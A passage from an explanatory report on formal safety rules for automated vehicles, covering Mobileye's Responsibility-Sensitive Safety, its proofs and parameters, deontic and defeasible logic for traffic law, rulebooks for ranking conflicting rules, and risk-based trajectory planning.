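RSS requires a car to assume that any hidden spot may contain a road user, moving at any speed up to a reasonable limit for that place. The limit allows a car pulling out past a building to creep forward until it has a clear view. Without it, the car could never pull out, because some hidden vehicle might be approaching fast enough to hit it.

The rule covers a child behind a parked van in the same way, using an assumed maximum speed at which a hidden pedestrian might enter the road. The lower this speed, the faster the car may drive past. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not specify the speed, although it largely determines how well the rule protects children on a street lined with parked cars.

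RSS also lets a car assume that other drivers keep their own safe distances. Suppose a car on a motorway is following another at 30 m/s, and the one ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car. Even with strong braking at 10 m/s², the follower needs 45 metres to stop, plus the distance it travels before the brakes act. Most drivers leave less room than that. RSS does not require the follower to leave it, because if the driver ahead had kept a safe distance, they could have stopped behind the stationary car instead of swerving. If the follower then hits the stationary car, RSS may hold neither driver responsible. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the crash, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such an accident has no clearly responsible party.

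### Making up for other people's mistakes

The duty to evade begins when another road user fails to make the proper response. Suppose a neighbouring car drifts into the lane and does not stop. The automated car predicts that its neighbour will carry on, then looks for a manoeuvre, such as braking or moving over, that prevents the collision and restores a safe distance. The manoeuvre must also respect the car's duties to everyone else nearby. If such a manoeuvre exists, the car must perform it. Mobileye adds that the car may have to break a traffic rule, for example by crossing a lane line to avoid an object that suddenly appears.

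The duty to evade applies only to manoeuvres that avoid the collision altogether, and RSS contains no measure of how badly anyone is hurt. Suppose a driver cuts in so late that full braking would reduce the impact speed from 50 to 20 km/h but could not prevent the crash. No manoeuvre meets the definition, so the duty does not apply. The basic response to a car coming in from the side is only to avoid drifting towards it, so a car that never braked could have complied. The duty also does not allow a car to scrape a neighbouring vehicle to miss a cyclist, since this would cause another crash.

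RSS sets a minimum, however, and a planner may brake even when RSS does not require it. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) adds that a vehicle should go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and should also eliminate unreasonable risk. The first requirement gives a company a reason to prevent crashes that other drivers cause, but a reason to make them less severe only if the count of failures also records severity.

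### What the proof shows

The proof for a single lane uses induction, the same stage-by-stage reasoning as the proof of passive safety. At the start the rear car is parked and has hit nobody, and it may set off only when the gap is safe. Before any crash, the gap must become unsafe. At that moment the rear car still has exactly the safe distance, which is enough to avoid a crash if it makes the proper response. It either gets back to a safe gap or stops without touching the car in front. If it stops, it must wait for a safe gap before moving again. Either way the gap is safe when the next stage begins, so the same argument applies.

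This proves that the rear car will never hit the front car, provided that:

- the front car never brakes harder than B and never reverses
- the rear car responds within ρ, does not accelerate by more than a in that time, and can then brake at b or harder
- the rear car has correct values for the gap and both speeds.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, on a road with several lanes, no cars collide if every car always makes its proper response. They call this "utopia" and extend it to pedestrians and hidden road users.

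The result is weaker on real roads, where many drivers do not comply. If two road users in plain view of each other collide, at least one of them failed to make a proper response. If a car kept to its duties, the other road user can therefore be shown to be responsible. Whether the car will crash less often than a human driver depends on how often other people break the assumptions, so the proof does not establish that it will.

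Even so, the induction solves the problem of harmless-looking moves that lead to a crash much later. Software only has to check the current distances and speeds, and an investigator can make the same check from a recording.

### Checking the mathematics

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) restates each RSS rule as a condition paired with a response. The condition may refer only to present positions and speeds. Whenever the condition is true, the response must avoid every collision and respect the five common-sense rules, so that other road users can rely on it. One car's proof can then assume the behaviour that another car's proof guarantees.

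Hasuo's main reservation is that each pair of condition and proper response covers only one scenario, such as following in one lane, and the number of driving scenarios is huge. He suggests letting an ordinary planner drive as long as a condition holds, with a simpler controller ready to take over and make the proper response. This protects the car in scenarios that have a proved rule, but in the others it relies on the planner alone.

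He also warns that most of the proofs were written by hand and could contain mistakes. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the lengthwise part of RSS with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. They proved that the distances for following and oncoming cars prevent collisions, and that any shorter distance allows a crash in the worst case. They left the sideways rules for later because a car can reverse its sideways drift without stopping first, so the same proof does not carry over directly.

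Strauss and Mitsch also derived a monitor from the proved model. In a simulation, it raised an alarm when a faulty controller kept accelerating for one step after it should have started braking. In *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues translated the RSS rules into signal temporal logic, the notation used to score how well a path complies, so that software can check drives against them.

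### Who chooses the numbers

The formula can't be applied until someone chooses values for its parameters, and small changes in those values can greatly change the safe distance. The distances below are for a speed of 20 m/s.

| Change from the worked example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Response time of 0.8 s instead of 0.5 s | 55 m |
| Own braking of at least 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 24 m |
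| Front car's braking of up to 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 48 m |
| Downhill slope of 10%, which costs both cars about 1 m/s² of braking | 59 m |
| Own braking of only 1 m/s² on ice, front car on a dry road | 217 m |

Choosing a value for B means deciding which crashes will not count as the rear car's fault. If a company assumes the car in front will brake at no more than 8 m/s² and it brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car can hit it at about 23 km/h after doing everything RSS required. For this to happen, the rear car would have to be accelerating when the braking began and then brake no harder than 4 m/s². If it braked at 8 m/s², it would stop in time.

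Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators should set the values, as they already do for speed limits, and that the values can differ between people and machines and between wet and dry roads. Mobileye still wants regulation to define "reasonable risk" formally. Meanwhile, developers have had to choose the values themselves. Intel, which bought Mobileye in 2017, published a free software library for RSS. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* describes the library's values as suggestions that can change at any time.

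Another way to choose them is to measure how people drive. Hasuo quotes figures from a study of recorded driving, including a response time of 0.3 seconds and acceleration of up to 2 m/s², which reduce the distance in the example to 34 metres. *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, from IAM in Arizona, describes a project to find representative values for safety measures in recordings of American drivers. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that forecasts how traffic will move, estimates acceleration and braking limits from the recent paths of nearby vehicles instead of fixing them in advance.

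Recordings are better evidence of what drivers usually do than of the worst they might do. Someone who has braked gently for ten minutes may still brake at 9 m/s² when a dog runs out, so a maximum braking rate estimated from those ten minutes would be too low.

### Too cautious for dense traffic

In *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network*, Ahn and Kim (2022) compared RSS with recorded driving and also found that it required more space than was necessary for safety, which could slow traffic.

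Merging is harder still. With the values in the worked example, a car joining a lane at 20 m/s needs 43 metres in front of it and, if the driver behind has the same response time and braking ability, 43 metres behind it. With its own length included, the car has to wait for a gap of about 90 metres. In a queue moving at 5 m/s, it would need a gap of about 18 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered this problem and reject any rule that lets a car change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because in most places such a car would block traffic. RSS lets a car move in front of someone who then has to slow down, as long as that person has room to do so gently. The parameter values determine how much room is needed, and requiring the rear car to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 almost halves it. Hasuo also mentions a version of the car-following rule that counts swerving as well as braking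 as a way to avoid the car in front. This makes the required distance much shorter, but only when there is free space to swerve into.

Mobileye's general defence is that vehicles cannot move at all without some risk. On a residential street with parked cars on both sides, the safest vehicle would drive slowly enough to stop for a child who shot out on an electric bike. No human drives like that, and Mobileye argues that society has already balanced safety against efficiency there. But the way people drive does not show that this balance is right.

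### Brakes, slopes and ice

The formula treats braking as a fixed property of each car, but braking also depends on the road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines this problem as part of a joint project with Intel to test and improve RSS. A car takes longer to stop on a downhill slope. In a bend, the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car and have less left to slow it. The brakes may also be hot or wet, which can weaken them. The other car's braking is even harder to predict, because its owner may have fitted better tyres and because it depends partly on how hard the driver can press the pedal.

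They also found crashes that the original formula misses because it compares only where the cars stop. This fails if the rear car has better brakes. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s comes up behind one travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car only at 4 m/s². If the rear car takes half a second to respond and doesn't accelerate during that time, the formula gives a safe distance of 21.3 metres. At 22 metres, the rear car's calculated stopping point is still behind the front car's, yet the cars collide about 2.6 seconds after the front car starts to brake. Avoiding the collision requires a gap of 23.5 metres. The original proof excluded this case by assuming that the rear car brakes less strongly. Koopman and colleagues include it by also calculating the gap needed up to the moment when the two speeds are equal, and using the larger distance.

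Ice is a harder problem, because a car that always allowed for the worst surface would stay 217 metres behind the car in front, even on a dry road. If ice were known to limit both cars to 1 m/s² of braking and acceleration, about 20 metres would be enough, because the front car could not stop quickly either. But that gap would be far too small if the front car then reached a dry patch.

Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the conditions a car may meet into many small sets, such as level dry road or icy hill, each with its own values and its own proof. This keeps the mathematics exact and lets the car drive normally in good weather. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right set, so the overall guarantee depends on how reliably the car identifies the road surface.

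### When the sensors are wrong

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that a car may break the first RSS rule if its sensors miss the vehicle ahead, so it argues that developers need to measure whether the sensors find every object that matters for safety. Smaller errors matter too. In the worked example, if the car in front is travelling at 18 m/s but the sensors report 20 m/s, the calculated safe distance is almost 5 metres too short.

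Mobileye treats perception as a separate problem from driving decisions. Engineers can count perception errors because whether there was a car ahead is a matter of fact, whereas two careful people may disagree about whether to yield at a junction. Mobileye aims for no crashes from driving decisions and very rare ones from perception. To make perception crashes that rare, it builds one system that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. If each missed a critical object once in 30,000 hours, and their errors were independent, both would miss it in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

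That multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. Heavy spray from a lorry may blind a camera and weaken lidar at once, making the combined error rate much higher than the product. Mobileye says only that using different kinds of sensor increases independence. Engineers can also add a margin for measurement error to each RSS distance, and Hasuo cites work on this approach. Koopman and colleagues observe that no finite margin makes the proof complete, because there is always a small chance of a run of wildly wrong readings.

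### Safety Force Field and IEEE 2846

In 2019 the chip maker Nvidia published a similar model called Safety Force Field, and Mobileye publicly accused it of copying RSS. Nvidia's model gives each road user a safety procedure, typically braking to a stop along the current path, and calculates the space they would occupy at each moment of the procedure. If two road users' spaces overlap, each must do at least as much to prevent a collision as its procedure would. When one car follows another, the model compares stopping distances in nearly the same way as RSS. The models differ more at junctions, where RSS uses right of way to decide who has to brake, while Safety Force Field checks for overlap and leaves traffic rules to other software. Both models assume limits on what other people will do, and both guarantee no collisions if everyone complies.

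In April 2022, IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical standards, published a standard on these shared assumptions, IEEE 2846. For a set of common scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must consider. It does not require RSS or any other particular model. It excludes errors in perception and prediction, and states that compliance does not guarantee a safe vehicle. A companion document, IEEE 3321, explains how to decide which assumptions apply as a scene changes and how to find values for them.

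IEEE (2026) reports that an amendment published in May 2026 adds scenarios and types of road user. The companies voting in the working group include Nvidia, Waymo and Zoox, but not Mobileye. China went further in adopting Mobileye's own model, RSS. According to Mobileye, an industry alliance there approved a standard in 2019 that uses RSS to define minimum safe distance, dangerous situations and proper response.

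### RSS in 2025 and 2026

Mobileye still builds its driving system on RSS. *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* (Mobileye, 2026) names RSS as one of two safety frameworks, alongside a design in which an independent "Guardian" layer checks every driving decision. The company has supplied this technology to other firms and plans to open its own driverless taxi service in an American city in 2027 (Mobileye, 2026).

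Researchers have been adapting RSS to uses its inventors did not plan for. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to cars that send some of their driving calculations to remote computers. If communicating with those computers slows the car's response, the safe distance has to grow. In the paper's worked example, it grows by nearly 4 metres for each extra tenth of a second.

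*ScenePilot* (2026) uses RSS to create difficult tests for driving software. The researchers found the standard distances too conservative for this purpose, because a car can be closer than they allow and still have plenty of time to avoid a crash. They replaced them with distances based on the physical limits of braking and steering. *ScenePilot* then searches for situations in which a crash is physically avoidable but the software being tested fails to avoid it.

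## Writing duties in logic and ranking rules that conflict

RSS expresses the rule "never run into the back of another vehicle" as a minimum following distance in metres. A car can use the formula to check whether the gap is too small, but the duty to brake when it is too small is still written in English. The formula also doesn't determine what a car should do after it has broken a rule, or which rule to follow when it can't follow them all. For decades, logicians have studied what someone ought to do after breaking a duty, and developers of automated vehicles have added methods for ranking rules that conflict.

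### What deontic logic adds

Deontic logic has operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. To explain why cars need it, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, compare four statements:

- The car will change lanes.
- The car can change lanes.
- The car sees to it that it changes lanes.
- The car ought to change lanes.

Changing lanes, seeing to it that the car changes lanes, and being obliged to change lanes are three different things. A car that skids on a slippery patch may change lanes without seeing to it, and a car that ought to change lanes may fail to do so.

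Temporal logic, the usual language for vehicle specifications, describes what happens at each moment and has no operator for "ought". A programmer could write the duty to stay in lane as "the car always stays in its lane", but that statement of fact becomes false as soon as the car leaves the lane. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so software given both "the car always stays in its lane" and "the car is outside its lane" could equally well conclude that the car should brake, speed up or turn round.

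Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a deontic logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, which represents the future as a branching tree. Each branch is one way events could go and has a number for how good it is. An action keeps some branches open and closes off the rest. An action is optimal if no other available action is better regardless of what other road users do. The car *ought* to bring something about if every optimal action guarantees it.

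In one of their examples, a car is behind a slower vehicle and could pass it by using the opposite lane. Suppose staying behind is worth 3, while passing is worth 2 if the opposite lane is empty and 0 if somebody is coming. Staying behind is better either way, so the car ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, it then chooses between returning to its lane and carrying on in the opposite one. Returning is better, so it ought to return. The programmer doesn't need a separate rule for cars that have already pulled out.

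*Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) shows that a duty to do something eventually can also disappear after a bad choice, even if the car could still do it. For example, a car that ought to change lanes for an exit might let a good gap go by. If driving on to the next exit is now the better course, the car no longer has a duty to change lanes.

### The RSS rules as obligations

In a 2021 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated several RSS rules into this logic. They left out the rules on limited visibility and on preventing avoidable crashes, which they considered too vague to formalise.

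The rule against rear-end collisions becomes "the car ought to see to it that it does not collide with the car ahead". If the car is already so close that every action ends in a collision, no action can guarantee avoiding one, so the definition of "ought" is not met and the obligation lapses. Programmers therefore don't need to add an exception for inevitable collision states. But the formula then requires nothing, not even braking to make the impact less severe.

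Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also consider a weaker version, in which the car ought to refrain from deliberately ensuring a collision. In this logic, a car does something deliberately only if it could have done otherwise, so a car that cannot avoid a collision complies automatically. The weaker version is useful over long periods, because no single action can guarantee an hour without collisions when other drivers can act freely. However, it only rules out making a collision certain, so on its own it would let a car speed towards a stationary queue that might move off in time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave collision prevention to a faster, lower-level controller.

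The rule "Right of way is given, not taken" is incomplete. If it only forbids drivers to take priority, everyone at a junction can obey it by waiting, and traffic comes to a standstill. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a duty for the road users as a group to see to it that one of them gets the right of way. This closes the logical gap, but no particular car has a duty to yield. If four cars arrive together and all wait, the group has failed in its duty, although no car has taken priority. Traffic codes address this with rules about who goes first.

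Even the ban on taking priority is hard to write correctly. One natural version says that a car ought either not to proceed or to have everyone else's permission. If the car is sliding on a wet road and cannot stop, it can meet this duty only by having permission, so it ought to make everyone else give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reject this conclusion as unreasonable and substitute "if the car has not been granted right of way, it does not proceed". But that rule still has an either-or logical form, so the same argument seems to apply to it.

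RSS also lets a car join a lane without waiting for a perfect gap. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write this as a permission, which means that the car has no duty to wait. It may still do so, but waiting would break the rule if the rule were an obligation.

Their main criticism is that RSS makes a car responsible only for collisions that involve it, not for crashes it helps cause between other people. For example, a car that keeps braking may cause the driver behind to brake and be hit by a third driver, and a car that cuts across two lanes may startle someone into a crash. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it, so if a car need not refrain from contributing to such a crash, it may contribute to it. This proof covers only crashes that the car's action guarantees, whereas in both examples the crash depends on how another driver reacts. RSS does have this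 gap, however, as do Gerdes and Thornton's three laws.

### A speed limit in temporal logic

Temporal logic works well for describing the behaviour that a duty requires. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, wrote out 19 driving rules for testing automated vehicles, most of them in signal temporal logic. Their speed limit is

G[T₁,T₂] ( ‖v(t)‖ < V )

G stands for "globally", which means at every moment, and the brackets after it give the start and end of the drive. ‖v(t)‖ is the car's speed at time t, and V is the limit. The formula means "at every moment from T₁ to T₂, the car's speed is below V". The rule about reaching the destination uses F, for "eventually", because the car needs to be at the destination at only one moment.

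A separate score, the square of the largest excess speed, measures how badly the car broke the limit. A car that reaches 56 km/h in a 50 km/h zone scores 36, whether it did so for a second or an hour. Because the rule's formula uses "<" instead of "≤", driving at exactly 50 km/h counts as a violation, unlike in ordinary traffic law, even though its score is zero.

### Rules with exceptions

Much of traffic law is harder to write down because its rules have exceptions. A defeasible rule is one that holds unless an exception applies. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, describe how another researcher, Bhuiyan, used defeasible deontic logic to encode the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. Queensland drives on the left, so drivers must normally overtake on the right. But they may pass on the left if the vehicle ahead is signalling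 a right turn. In simplified form:

- r₁: overtaking ⇒ passing on the left is forbidden
- r₂: overtaking a vehicle that is signalling right ⇒ passing on the left is permitted
- r₂ > r₁

These rules contradict each other in ordinary logic whenever the vehicle ahead signals right. In defeasible logic, r₂ defeats r₁ while the signal is on, and the ban applies again when the signal goes off. A programmer can add another exception without rewriting r₁. Bhuiyan tested the encoding on simulated overtaking scenarios and had experts interpret the results.

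The default applies whenever the car fails to detect an exception, so if its sensors miss a police officer stopping traffic at a green light, the car drives through the junction.

Some traffic rules have exceptions that can't be listed in full. The German road code requires a driver to keep enough distance, "generally", to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. Lukas Westhofen and four colleagues at the German Aerospace Center formalised this rule with lawyers and a carmaker, and describe the work in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022). The lawyers could name some exceptions, such as driving in a convoy or setting off in a queue, but not all of them. The team therefore wrote one formula for drives that certainly comply and another for drives that certainly don't. A vehicle following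 closely in a convoy complies, while one following too closely outside a convoy at 15 metres per second breaks the rule. If the same vehicle is travelling at 5 metres per second, neither formula applies because it may be setting off in a queue, so a person has to decide.

The team found more than 160 rules relevant to motorway driving and formalised 111 of them. It formalised 62% of these completely, while the other 38% contained terms it could define only partly or not at all. Westhofen and colleagues also warn that engineers and lawyers may mean different things by the same word. For example, an engineer might train a car to recognise only wheeled road vehicles, while a lawyer would also count trams as vehicles. The car could then break the law near a tram even though its formula is correct.

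Collenette and colleagues took a simpler approach to the British Highway Code. Their program stores each rule as a situation and a list of actions, and labels each action "must" if the law requires it or "should" if the code only recommends it. When visibility is seriously reduced, for example, the program returns "must: headlights on" and "should: fog lights on". It has 313 such entries, each marked for normal driving or for emergencies, where most rules don't apply. They also noticed an unwritten ranking in the code. A police officer's directions override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override the everyday rules. They did not program this ranking, and their software doesn't check for conflicts. If one rule recommends moving left and another recommends staying put, the car receives both recommendations and has to choose between them.

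The wording of drivers' duties is a larger obstacle. In *Smart automotive technology adherence to the law*, McLachlan, Neil and colleagues contrast these duties with the rules for manufacturers, which are precise enough to translate easily. Drivers' duties use flexible terms such as "reasonable care" to cover unforeseen situations. Some were also written with a human driver in mind. British drivers must use their mirrors effectively, but a car with sensors on every side may not need mirrors. Drivers must also make sure that children are wearing seat belts. Without a driver, this duty might pass to an adult passenger or to the car, which could be prevented from moving. McLachlan and colleagues regard this as a choice for legislators because translating the existing text cannot settle it.

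### Two teams and the same two rules

Two companies, Motional and Kontrol, tested how far translations of the same law can differ. Motional develops automated vehicles, and Kontrol makes software that checks whether vehicles obey traffic rules. Without consulting each other, a team for each company formalised two Nevada traffic laws, which require drivers to yield at intersections and to signal before turning. The teams had agreed beforehand on a template that covered a rule's purpose, when it applies, and the formula that defines a violation.

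The Motional and Kontrol teams used similar mathematics but interpreted the law differently. Motional's team looked for the purpose behind each law, which made its rules broader and stricter. Kontrol's team kept as close to the wording as it could and assumed that other laws covered whatever the text left out. The signalling law, for instance, sets a minimum distance but no maximum. Only Motional added a maximum, which it took from other sources, so a car that leaves its indicator on for a kilometre could break Motional's rule while obeying Kontrol's.

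The yielding law doesn't define "yield". One possible reading is that the car must stay out of the whole intersection until the other vehicle has left it. Another is that the car must stay out of only the area where their paths cross. The choice of reading affects how well the car has to predict the other vehicle's path.

Nevada's signalling law is hard to write in logic even though it specifies distances. Drivers must signal for at least 100 feet before a turn in a business or residential district and for at least 300 feet elsewhere, but a car that has just turned onto an 80-foot block cannot signal for 100 feet before the next corner. Another Nevada law limits travel in a centre turn lane to 200 feet before a left turn. If entering that lane counts as a separate manoeuvre, a car outside these districts cannot signal for the required 300 feet before turning left. Compliance is also harder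 to check in real time, because software that checks a car as it drives may keep only the last few seconds of data, while a complete recording shows how long the indicator was on.

These examples show that the same drive can be lawful under one careful translation of the law and unlawful under another, so "the car obeys traffic law" is not a precise claim until someone publishes the formulas. Two teams and two laws are too few to show how often such disagreements occur.

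Language models can now do part of this kind of work. Chang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn summaries of California crash reports into programs that recreate each situation in a simulator. Each program took about 30 seconds and usually needed only minor corrections. A person can check such a program by comparing the simulation with the report, but a translated law is harder to check because it has to be right even in situations nobody has thought of.

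### Rulebooks

Rules can conflict even when each is translated perfectly into logic. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to rank them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company that later became part of Motional, and used the method on its cars.

A rulebook consists of a set of rules and a partial order that ranks them but may leave some pairs unranked. Each rule is a function that gives every possible path a score of zero if the path complies and a higher score the more badly it breaks the rule. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly. The planner chooses a path that no other path beats.

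The scores matter because Censi and colleagues expect cars to break rules sometimes. For the speed limit, they suggest multiplying the time spent above the limit by the largest excess. One second at 56 km/h in a 50 km/h zone then scores 6 and an hour scores 21,600, whereas the squared excess is 36 for both. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A car that cannot avoid a pedestrian still has a reason to brake, because braking reduces that energy. In deontic logic, the obligation lapsed and left no such reason. Hard constraints can also rule out every path, but a rulebook always leaves the planner at least one to choose, because there is always a path to which no alternative is better.

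Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line and no oncoming traffic. The rulebook has three rules, which cover how much space the car leaves the cyclist, crossing the centre line, and delay. The figures in this example are invented.

| Path | Metres short of a 1.5 m gap | Seconds across the line | Seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
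| Cross the line and pass | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 30 |

If the rules are ranked cyclist, line, delay, the car stays behind the cyclist. Staying behind and crossing the line both give the cyclist enough room, but crossing breaks the second rule. If the ranking is cyclist, delay, line, the car crosses. Squeezing past is ruled out under both rankings because it breaks the top rule.

Suppose the rulebook puts the cyclist first and does not rank crossing the line against delay. Crossing the line and staying behind the cyclist both still rank above squeezing past, but neither ranks above the other, so the planner may choose either. Censi and colleagues intend this freedom because they think a specification should not settle details that nobody cares about. But another driver may well care whether taxis cross solid lines.

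A programmer could instead give the line and delay equal rank and add their scores, with 5 penalty points for each second across the line and 1 for each second of delay. Crossing then scores 20 points and staying behind scores 30, so the car crosses. If the delay were only 10 seconds, the car would stay behind. A strict lexical ranking cannot make this distinction, because a long delay never outweighs a small violation of a higher rule.

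### Who sets the order

Censi and colleagues propose that, ideally, national regulations would set the main priorities after public debate, and developers would fill in the rest until every pair of paths has an order. They prove that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference already settled: ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into one score, and adding a new rule at the bottom. So if a regulator ranked the cyclist's space first and left the rest open, no company could use these changes to make squeezing past acceptable.

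This protection is weaker for rules that regulators add after a crash. A new rule about school buses, for example, would belong near the top of the ranking, where it could reverse preferences the rulebook had already settled. Developers would then need to recheck the whole rulebook.

A company can also order the rules in a way that protects itself. In another example from Censi and colleagues, a car can either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. They split the collision rule in two and put avoiding at-fault collisions above avoiding others, so the car hits the obstacle. They believe this fully captures RSS, although it leaves out the safe distances that RSS uses to assign responsibility. A strict ranking by fault also leaves out severity. If the obstacle were a person who had fallen into the road, the car would hit them rather than scrape the oncoming vehicle.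 Under Gerdes and Thornton's three laws, which put pedestrians and cyclists first, the car would scrape the vehicle instead.

### Rulebooks and people's judgements

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) compared a rulebook with the opinions of experienced drivers. The researchers, most of them at Motional, made simulated videos of a car driving through 92 traffic situations in several ways. Sixty-five people with at least 20,000 miles of driving in North America watched pairs of videos and picked the more reasonable drive. They judged 1,682 pairs, usually with many people judging each. Experts had written the rulebook's 14 rules without seeing these judgements.

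The rulebook could not rank 118 of the pairs. Most of these required a choice between driving too close to a vehicle on the left and driving too close to one on the right, and the experts had not ranked one above the other. On the remaining pairs, the rulebook agreed with the crowd's overall preference 78.9% of the time. A random forest, a statistical model trained on the judgements, reached 82.3% on the full set. The typical participant agreed with the crowd 84.1% of the time, so no rulebook could be expected to come close to 100%. When a simple decision tree was added to handle unranked pairs, the rulebook matched the crowd on 87% of the pairs where people largely agreed, but only 57% of those where they were most divided.

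One disagreement between the rulebook and human judges raises doubt about strict ranking. In one drive the car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, and in the other it went slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked staying on the correct side of the road above keeping enough distance, so it rated the close pass as better. All 14 people who judged the pair chose the other drive. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data.

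A model trained only to match most human judgements can get a rare and serious case badly wrong. In another pair of drives, the car hit a pedestrian in one and a vehicle in the other. Of 34 people, 29 preferred the drive that hit the vehicle. The rulebook also rated that drive as better, but the random forest rated it as worse. With a rulebook, anyone can read which collision is treated as worse.

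The study covered only sunny weather on two simple maps, with no cyclists or traffic lights, and viewers couldn't always tell from the videos whether the car had hit something. It measured what looked reasonable to people, so it cannot show which drives were safer.

Chang and colleagues tested their 2026 rulebook on the same judgements. Nineteen rules can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so they sorted the rules into groups and ranked the groups, with collision prevention in the top one. This rulebook agreed with the crowd about 81% of the time. Agreement rose to about 86% when they let the order of the lower groups vary between situations. They chose those orders to fit the same judgements, so the increase doesn't show how well the method would work in new situations, but it does suggest that how people rank the rules depends on the situation. For example, when several pedestrians came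 close to the car, the standard order favoured swerving to give them room, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had created the problem.

The exact wording of a rule mattered too. Chang and colleagues tried a version of the wrong-side rule that checked only the centre of the car instead of its whole outline. The change reversed 69 of the rulebook's choices and lowered its agreement with the crowd by about two percentage points, although both versions are reasonable readings of "drive on the correct side".

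### When a car may break a traffic rule

D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that existing American law already supplies the most important part of the order. They propose three ranked rules:

1. The vehicle keeps its duty of care to all road users.
2. It actively avoids harm.
3. It follows the traffic code.

A vehicle may cross a line or exceed the speed limit to avoid a collision, but only if it takes reasonable care towards everyone else. The legal basis is the defence of necessity, under which someone may break a law to prevent a greater harm. D'Amato and colleagues note that appeal courts have accepted preventing harm to people as a defence for speeding.

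The order also settles the standard dilemma in which a pedestrian steps out and the car can avoid them only by swerving into oncoming traffic. The duty of care to the people in the other lane ranks above avoiding harm, and swerving would breach it, so the car should stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can. It doesn't have to predict how many people each crash would kill or compare the value of their lives.

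Outside emergencies, D'Amato and colleagues want vehicles to follow the traffic code strictly, even where human drivers routinely speed. A legislature could then change how the vehicles drive by changing the code. J. Christian Gerdes, a co-author, had taken a less strict approach in earlier work with Thornton, which treated most traffic law as a cost. In the cyclist example, the car can obey all three rules by staying behind the cyclist, so it has no necessity defence for crossing the solid line to save 30 seconds.

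Translating these principles into engineering requirements is more work than D'Amato and colleagues suggest. They conclude that this is all developers need to do, without new laws or endless philosophical debate, but the top rule rests on "duty of care", one of the vague terms that are hardest to formalise. They propose expressing it as safety margins similar to those in RSS, so someone again has to choose the numbers.

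Two real incidents described by Chang and colleagues show how the ranking would work. A scooter rider fell into the road in front of a Waymo car, which swerved into the next lane and almost crossed into oncoming traffic. The three rules permit that swerve if the car first checked that the lane was clear. In the other incident, a Tesla drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle and give its passengers a smoother ride. None of the three rules covers comfort, so unless the puddle was dangerous, the Tesla should have slowed down and driven through it.

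## Limiting the probability and severity of harm

Whether the puddle in front of the Tesla was dangerous depends on how likely the car was to skid and how badly a skid could have hurt someone. Engineers combine these two quantities into risk, usually by multiplying them:

R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do. Every path has some chance of causing harm, so a specification based on risk limits that chance instead of requiring it to be zero.

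Noah Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) takes an example from a Google patent. An automated car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would let the car see the light, but with a small risk of a crash. The patent gives being hit by an oncoming vehicle a penalty of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, so the expected penalty is 2. If the car needs to turn right at the light, moving left is certain to interfere with the turn, which has a penalty of 50. Interfering with the turn therefore counts 25 times as much as the risk of a crash. The figures are only an illustration, but they give one crash the same penalty as interfering with 400 turns.

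### How a planner calculates risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that calculates the risk to every nearby road user. The researchers built the planner at the Technical University of Munich, and the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

Suppose the car is about to overtake a cyclist. The software generates many possible paths for the car, and a neural network predicts where the cyclist will be at each tenth of a second. Each prediction is a two-dimensional normal distribution, which is like a cloud that is densest at the most likely position and thins out around it. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, explains that the collision probability is the share of this cloud inside the car's outline:

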